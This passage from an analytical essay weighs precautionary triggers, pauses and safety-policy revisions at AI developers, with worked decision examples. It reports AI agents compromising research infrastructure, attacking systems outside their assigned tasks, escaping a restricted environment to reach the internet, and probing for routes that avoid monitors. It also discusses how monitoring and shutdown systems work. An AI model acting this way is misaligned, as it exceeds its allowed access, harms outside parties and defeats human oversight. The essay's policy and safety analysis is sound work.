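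Gardiner's last condition is the hardest to meet for AI. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure their illness cares a lot about the gains, which is why Bostrom counts the deaths that delay would cause. Safeguards that leave most of a model's uses intact meet the condition more easily than a long pause does. A developer willing to estimate the probability of danger and the loss ratio doesn't need the principle, since a high loss ratio already gives it a low action threshold.

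### The value of waiting

When harm is irreversible, even a decision-maker with no special fear of the worst case has a reason for caution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its value might become clearer later. Because a preserved area can still be developed but development cannot be undone, a calculation that compares only the expected benefits of the two choices will favour development too often.

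The same applies to publishing a model's weights, which a developer cannot take back once others have copied them. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and publishing it brings a benefit of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 150 if it is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3, which is better than never publishing. If waiting six months would reveal whether the model is safe but reduce the benefit to 18, the developer could wait and publish only a safe model, for an expected value of 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

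Waiting is valuable here because the developer expects to learn something. If it learned nothing from six months of research and then published the model anyway, the expected value would fall to 1.2. Waiting is worthwhile if the research has at least a 12% chance of settling the question. Waiting is less valuable if the developer can undo the release. If the developer offered the model only through its own servers and could withdraw it after a loss of 15, releasing it at once would be worth 16.5, slightly more than waiting.

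The argument can also support waiting before imposing a costly rule. Robert Pindyck, another economist, pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) that a policy can require investments nobody can recover, which is a reason to learn more before adopting it. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and there is a 20% chance that the danger it prevents is real, in which case the loss without it would be 60. Adopting the safeguard now costs 10, less than the expected loss of 12 from never adopting it. But if the developer will soon learn whether the danger is real, and a real danger would do only 5 units of harm in the meantime, waiting has an expected cost of 3 (20% of 15). If the harm during the wait would exceed 40, adopting the safeguard immediately is better.

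The case for waiting depends on which mistake is harder to reverse and how soon better evidence will arrive. A company can remove a filter within days, which favours installing one early. It may never regain a lead lost during a pause, though, and a law may be hard to repeal. But if a catastrophe could happen before the evidence arrives, a delayed precaution may come too late to prevent it.

### Four precautionary classifications

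Anthropic moved towards a "not excluded" trigger in October 2024. Its policy had relied on tests specified in advance, but the revision required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious.

The new rule first led to stronger safeguards in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. It applied the safeguards without determining that the model had crossed the threshold.

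Anthropic's response was fairly narrow. It added classifiers that scan requests and answers in real time and block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also adopted more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The company expected the classifiers to use a moderate amount of extra computing power and occasionally block legitimate questions. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found the model was below the threshold.

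OpenAI did much the same two months later. It classified ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025). In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI also treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber capability, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

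OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level for cyber capability. Reuters reports in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification in *Path to Astra* (2026). It then began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

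| Model | Precautionary classification | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3, mainly for weapons risk | Nine months later, Anthropic still found the evidence on biology ambiguous |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biological and chemical | A trial of models from the same period gave inconclusive results |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cyber | A later OpenAI model reached Critical within seven months |
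| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possibly Critical, cyber | OpenAI confirmed the level 25 days later |

Astra is the clearest case for a precautionary default. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those 25 days working under weaker controls on a model it later judged Critical. OpenAI made both judgements itself, but there is also some outside evidence that the model is unusually capable. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a full simulation, that version carried out an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result makes the alarm harder to dismiss as publicity, though it does not establish where the Critical threshold lies.

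A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to test than its ability to help with biological weapons, because researchers can let it attack a simulated network and see whether it succeeds.

### Were the biology alarms false?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that gives the best evidence on the biology classifications. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use the internet but no chatbots, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

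Participants received safety training and lessons in using language models, but no laboratory protocols. They had to work out which materials to order and how to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus widely used in gene therapy.

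Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If they had truly doubled it, a trial of this size would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting the difference. The result is only about 2.5 times as likely if the models made no difference as it is if they doubled the success rate.

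Other measures were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. People with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The models were less helpful with assembling DNA, where they often supplied incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

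Hong and colleagues then combined the task results in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. They added this analysis after the trial, when completion rates turned out to be low, so it is weaker evidence than a result on the measure they had registered in advance.

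For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, the interval implies a success rate with AI of about 5% to 15%. Karnofsky's example of a tripwire was a more than 10% chance that an amateur would succeed, though his amateur also had to build and release a weapon. The 2025 classifications could therefore seem like false alarms to someone who believes the lower end of the interval, but justified to someone who believes the upper end.

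The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into capable virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about what a determined person with more time, money and help could do, and such a person may be the greater threat. The trial also did not test the later stages of making and using a weapon. Even a small effect might matter if many people tried, since one success could be catastrophic.

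The trial also cannot show that newer models are safe, since they may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. The results appeared about six months after the trial ended. In explaining its revised policy that month, Anthropic (2026) complained that more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies finish. This weakens the case for waiting for evidence before adding safeguards, because the evidence will usually concern a model that developers have already replaced.

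The biology alarms are best described as unresolved. Even if they prove false, adding safeguards could have been right at the time. A narrow filter is far less disruptive than a pause, so a small probability of a serious biological attack is enough to justify the filter.

### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's precautionary default was harder to keep when it required a pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

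Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed most quick biology tests but the company could not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. Ambiguous evidence had been enough for Anthropic to add its own safeguards but was too weak to persuade other companies and governments to act.

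Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. The version in force since 8 July 2026 commits it to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it must match their protections and delay until it does.

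Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these situations apply. Under the old policy, it could be required to respond when it was unsure whether a model was dangerous. Now it may have no obligation to delay when it is unsure about its competitors. Suppose a test catches 97% of dangerous models, but Anthropic can establish one of these situations in only a fifth of cases. If the two are unrelated, the policy guarantees a delay for about 19% of dangerous models.

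Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it clarified in April (Anthropic, 2026). It states in its current policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This leaves room for good judgement, but it is not a risk trigger in the sense used here, because the policy does not fix the response in advance.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the change for GovAI, thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they became more positive about the new policy as they studied it. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the overall risk from its models. These reports are useful, but they rely mostly on Anthropic's account of itself and do not themselves reduce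 the risk.

### Triggers that move as models approach them

Critics have long suspected that companies will relax a threshold when a model gets close to it. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made one such complaint after the release of Opus 4. A reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word by treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 without declaring that it had. Anyone can use Anthropic's changelog and GovAI's analysis to check what the company changed and why.

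| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt would prompt more tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability did not need ASL-3 protection |
| March 2025 | It no longer promised to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
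| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | The main weapons risk came from many users getting round the filters, not from theft |
| February 2026 | It dropped the pause commitment and the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research | Pausing alone could let less careful companies take the lead; fixed lists of future safeguards were too rigid |

The October 2024 change looks at least partly like learning, since the same revision put the burden on Anthropic to show that its models were far from each threshold. The May 2025 change may also have been sensible, but it came eight days before the release of the first model that needed the standard, so outsiders had little time to object.

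The timing in February 2026 is more troubling, because Anthropic removed a threshold just as its precautionary default was about to matter. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later its new policy removed the threshold for that ability and kept only a higher one, for AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its later models, so it did not ignore the problem.

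Across the industry, outsiders often have even less information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. The review also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. If a company publishes no log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

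A company should have to publish its reasons before a loosened rule takes effect, and an outside body should judge whether the new evidence supports the change. Some critics would instead hold companies to the rules that people would probably have written in 2020, when a model that deceived its testers might have seemed an obvious reason to stop. That would prevent people from getting used to each new warning sign, but it is a weaker safeguard because those rules could also have been wrong, as Anthropic came to believe about its first threshold for self-copying.

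Other critics think the thresholds are too high. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is that AI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. If "several" means six, OpenAI could make two and a half years' worth of progress before the trigger fires. Anthropic's current threshold likewise depends partly on a doubling in the overall rate of progress. Its July 2026 revision clarifies that AI would not meet this condition if it sped up research but other factors slowed progress by as much.

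One proposed alternative is to have an independent body decide on a halt when METR's time horizon passes two months of human work. This would probably trigger a halt earlier, but two months is roughly 330 working hours, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. The independent body would still need a default decision for when measurements are inconclusive.

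The opposite complaint is that precautionary triggers burden safe models and their users. Even a good filter can produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 in every million conversations about biology are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It would block about 5,000 legitimate conversations to stop nine or ten malicious ones. This may be acceptable if it prevents a pandemic, but the students and researchers who are blocked have good reason to ask for fewer errors or a way to prove who they are. Anthropic's policy now includes exemptions for trusted users, and the company describes the overall burden of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable.

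A precaution can also outlast the uncertainty that justified it. Anthropic called its ASL-3 protections provisional in May 2025, but by July 2026 it had promised to maintain or improve them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That is sensible if newer models are more dangerous, but a harmless model could remain restricted because nobody can prove it is safe. A company that adopts a precautionary default should therefore set a date to review it and state in advance what evidence would lead it to lift or tighten the restrictions.

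## Triggers that respond in steps, and what pauses have cost

Many smaller measures fall between lifting a precaution and pausing training. A *graded trigger* uses them to increase the response in steps as the evidence gets stronger.

### A cheaper first step

A cheaper response is worthwhile at a lower chance of danger. In the running example, suppose a model with hidden aims would do harm equal to 100 times the cost of a month's pause, and the pause would avert 55% of that harm. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1.8%. A week of extra testing might avert only 10% of the harm, but if it costs a twentieth as much as the pause, it is worthwhile above 0.5%.

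A developer with several responses to choose from should ask what each adds to the one below it. If the smaller response costs *C*<sub>1</sub> and averts a share *e*<sub>1</sub> of the loss, and the larger one costs *C*<sub>2</sub> and averts *e*<sub>2</sub>, the developer should move up when

*q* > (*C*<sub>2</sub> − *C*<sub>1</sub>)/[(*e*<sub>2</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>)*L*]

The table applies this to the test for hidden aims, with invented figures and a month's pause as the unit of cost.

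| Response | Cost | Loss averted | Best when the chance of danger is | Ends after | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More testing** | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5% to 1% | One week | A different kind of test finds nothing |
| **Restricted use** | 0.25 | 30% | 1% to 3% | One month | Researchers can explain the odd behaviour |
| **Short pause** | 1 | 55% | 3% to 20% | One month | The developer has corrected the cause, and outsiders have repeated the tests |
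| **Long pause** | 6 | 80% | Above 20% | Six months | Outsiders confirm the correction with tests the developer has not seen |

The short pause now begins at 3% instead of 1.8%, because restricting use already prevents part of the loss at lower cost. A graded trigger therefore responds earlier than a single-step one but pauses later. With the earlier test and 5% of models dangerous, it would pause 23% of harmless models, while a trigger that can only pause for a month would pause 32%. It would pause 90% of dangerous models instead of 94%, but most of the dangerous models it paused would get the long pause. Its total cost is about 16% lower.

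More steps are not always better. If restricting use averted only 12% of the loss, it would never be the best choice, and the developer should go straight from extra testing to a pause.

Each step needs an end date, because a short pause could otherwise become permanent, and people who fear that will resist starting one. It also needs a condition for the developer to meet, so that training doesn't resume on a dangerous model just because the time is up. If the developer has not met the condition by the end date, it should move up a step or justify to an outside body why it should stay at the current one.

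### Confirming an alarm with a second test

Suppose a developer uses the test described earlier, with its cut-off set for a loss ratio of 100, and gives each model that fails it a second, independent test. The second test catches 95% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones. The developer pauses only if a model fails both tests. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous.

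| | First test alone | Both tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | 97% | 92% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 43% | 4% |
| **Dangerous models caught** | 48 | 46 |
| **Harmless models paused** | 411 | 41 |
| **False-alarm ratio** | 89% | 47% |

The total cost of errors falls from about 580 units to about 450, so the second test is worth running if it costs less than about a quarter of a month's pause for each model.

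The second test lets through two or three dangerous models that the first test had caught, but it spares about 370 harmless ones a pause. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 150 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the developer should pause on the first result alone or make the second test more sensitive.

The gain is smaller if both tests make the same mistakes. If every harmless model that fails the second test would also have failed the first, 10% of harmless models fail both, and the false-alarm ratio is 67% instead of 47%. The hit rate can also fall, because a model that learns from the first test what the testers are looking for may behave better on the second. If the second test catches only 70% of the dangerous models that reach it, the two tests together miss 16 of the 50.

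Confirmation also takes time. A positive first result raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 11%. After that result, letting training continue for another day is a mistake if a dangerous model has more than about a 0.3% chance of doing its damage that day. The developer can avoid this risk by pausing until the second result arrives. If that takes three days, the temporary pauses add about 46 units to the total cost, which stays well below 580.

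OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The time limit stops teams from continuing the activity just because they are still investigating.

### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

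Two tests may be too many for an obvious case and too few for a hard one. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In his method, the tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the results so far and stops when the product is high enough to indicate danger or low enough to indicate safety. If *α* is the false-alarm rate the tester will accept and *β* the acceptable share of misses, the two limits are approximately

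(1 − *β*)/*α* and *β*/(1 − *α*)

For error rates of 1% each, the tester stops when the results are 99 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one, or the reverse. In the worst of the three tests described earlier, the average scores of safe and dangerous models are only one standard deviation apart. A fixed plan would need 22 independent runs of that test to reach these error rates, while Wald's method needs about ten on average.

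Repeating a test without adjusting its limits raises the chance of a false alarm. A test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless models each time will flag 64% of them at least once in 20 independent runs. Wald's limits prevent this, but only if each result is new evidence.

A model may also become dangerous partway through training. The theory of *quickest detection* covers how to raise an alarm soon after such a change without raising too many before it. In a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, the tester keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a set level. The resets prevent a long quiet period from pushing the total so low that it hides a later change.

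If a developer runs the same weak test once a day and accepts a false alarm every 100 days on average, this method detects the change after about six days. Making false alarms 100 times rarer increases the delay to only about 15 days. But if the danger shifts the scores by half as much, the delay at that lower false alarm rate is about 49 days, and a model that hides the change completely would never set off the alarm.

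Developers already watch for such changes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment throughout training to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. It also reports that models which often reason about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A trigger based only on test scores could therefore raise false alarms about such models, although models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use.

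OpenAI also monitors its agents in stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first screen that uses few resources and allows some false alarms, followed by checks that use more.

### Letting each responder set a threshold

A yes-or-no alarm gives everyone the same threshold. A hospital that needs an hour to move its patients may do best to act on a 2% chance of a tornado, while a driver who can quickly reach shelter might wait for 20%. An alarm set at 10% would come too late for the hospital and too early for the driver. If forecasters give the probability instead, each can act at the threshold that suits them.

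By one estimate, probabilistic tornado warnings would save the United States $76 million to $139 million a year compared with yes-or-no warnings. The saving depends on people understanding the probabilities and acting on them sensibly.

An AI developer could also publish the probability behind an alarm. A 2% chance that a model can break into power systems might be too low to justify a pause, but high enough for electricity companies to check their defences. These probabilities would be much less reliable than tornado forecasts, because forecasters can check theirs against thousands of past storms. A range would reflect that uncertainty better than a single figure. A company that needs two years to replace old equipment could then plan around the upper end.

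### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, and each of the four main episodes stopped some activities while others went on.

| Episode | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | Some training of models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | Smaller training runs, tests, other research and customer products |
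| **OpenAI, September** | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, for up to 11 days | ChatGPT and the public service for software developers |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | A public release planned for October | Work on later models |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Some higher-risk training and outside cyber tests, for several weeks | Other training and public products |

The first episode began on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities then gave the company a second reason for caution. Altman gave a third in an interview with Heath, quoted by thezvi, saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". On 18 August, OpenAI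 announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring, which had missed some of the training and internal use in which models could use tools. The company says this had a "great cost" and delayed research, but has not given a total. Experts estimated that investigating the July incident used $4 million to $15 million of computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That estimate leaves out the delay and the engineers' time, so it is a poor measure of the pause's cost.

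The safeguards that followed may use more computing than the pause wasted. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors. If that activity takes up more than about a third of the company's computing, a year of monitoring uses more than 25 days of the company's total computing. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days combined, but they wasted less than that because OpenAI moved much of the computing to safety research and monitoring.

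News reports give different dates for the incident that caused the September pause. NDTV dates it to 2 September, but Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's incident report at length, gives 20 September. The earlier date is probably a misprint, because OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and said, in a statement quoted by The Tribune, that this was 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and extended the pause to other work later, so some of that work may have stopped for fewer than 11 days.

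Reports also differ on what caused the pause. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to incidents involving government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself linked it to a separate escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot.

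OpenAI had argued that its training was safe partly because models could not reach the live internet. When that proved false, it set two conditions for resuming: it had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and testers had to attack the system again. These conditions resemble those in a graded trigger, but OpenAI wrote them after the alarm and set no end date. It also abandoned the affected run, although that run's reward system was already penalising the behaviour.

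During the pause, OpenAI's testing agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. They found no easy route that also hid their activity from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that the exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and that its developers have since released corrected versions. OpenAI has not published the cost of this pause either.

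OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in response to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI said it had delayed the model to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If that model replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned. OpenAI lost some sales in that time, but it may have avoided the cost of withdrawing a faulty product.

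Anthropic's partial pause followed a review of more than 141,000 cyber test runs that found three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems because of faulty test settings. Qianlong, a Beijing news site, reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Each month of this reassignment equals about 12 years of one engineer's time. The review was probably expensive, but there was only one incident in about 47,000 runs, so a small test would almost certainly have missed the problem.

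Losing ground to rivals may do more harm than any of these. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that America cannot pause because China will not. The summer pause did no obvious damage to OpenAI's position, since the company released GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest run. But that pause lasted only a few weeks, which is too short to test Bessent's claim. His claim would matter much more for the six-month step in the example.

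### Were any of these false alarms?

Probably none of the four was a false alarm about the immediate problem. Agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and a model had got around its internet restrictions. GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge because outsiders cannot examine the model, but OpenAI was reportedly worried about behaviour it had seen in tests.

It is unresolved whether any of the four cases signaled a danger of catastrophe. A model that consults a chatbot to finish a search task may have no aim beyond finishing it. The flaws that OpenAI found during its September pause are good evidence that the pause was useful, but weaker evidence that the alarm was a sign of something worse, because a thorough search of any complex system would probably find some flaws.

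The lack of obvious false alarms does not mean that companies have set their triggers well. If 89% of alarms were false, as with the sensitive trigger in the example, the chance of four true alarms in a row would be about 1 in 7,000. With the two-stage trigger, it would be about 8%. Companies that pause only when a problem is already obvious will have few false alarms but will tend to pause late. The companies might also have had smaller alarms that they never announced.

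The response can be slow even when the alarm is correct. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected the agent's behaviour and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. In November, OpenAI announced a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output also stops if the system itself breaks down, which is a sensible default for a machine. However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the run. A rule fixed in advance, unlike faster equipment, could have ended the staff's uncertainty in September.

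### When small steps replace large ones

A developer that can always order more tests may never pause. The temptation to keep testing instead is strongest when a pause would be most expensive, because the developer can point to the extra tests as proof that it is acting.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some employees believed they could still fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI pointed to safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, but neither company had announced a general halt.

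That does not prove that small measures had displaced a larger one, since the evidence may not have justified a halt. In the example, though, a small measure is a poor substitute for a large one when the chance of danger is 50%. A long pause then has an expected cost of 16 units, including the harm it fails to avert, while a week of extra testing has an expected cost of 45, only slightly less than the 50 for doing nothing.

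The trigger should move up a step automatically when the developer misses a deadline, and move down only when new evidence supports it. Restarted tests should count as part of the same step. Otherwise the developer could extend a week of testing indefinitely by starting the tests again.

Removing the small steps would not solve the problem, because the developer might ignore a strict rule. At a 10% chance of danger, a month's pause has an expected cost of 5.5 units, restricted use 7.25 and no response 10. If the developer would carry out the pause less than about 61% of the time, a rule that reliably restricts use is better. Anthropic kept its narrower safeguards after it dropped its commitment to pause, which suggests that developers do face this choice.

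### More alarms for the people who respond

A graded trigger also produces more false alarms, which people may tire of. In the example, about 540 of the 950 harmless models would set off at least one step, compared with 300 for the trigger whose only response is a month's pause. But only 220 would lead to a pause, so the executives who have to approve pauses would see fewer false alarms than under the single-response trigger. The engineers and reviewers below them would handle the extra ones.

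The developer can reduce that burden by automating the smallest steps. Extra tests can start without alerting anyone, and a daily summary may be enough for weak alerts. Urgent messages should go out only when somebody has to make a decision. The tornado studies suggest that false alarms wear people down less when responding is easy, but a reviewer who has cleared 99 harmless alerts may still give the hundredth only a quick look.

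A 30-minute limit could make this worse if reviewers learn that declaring an alert false is the easiest way to keep a run going. The developer can check for this by inserting staged alerts and having a second team re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses its stopping system, or how many false alerts have led to interventions. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers are coping with the alerts.
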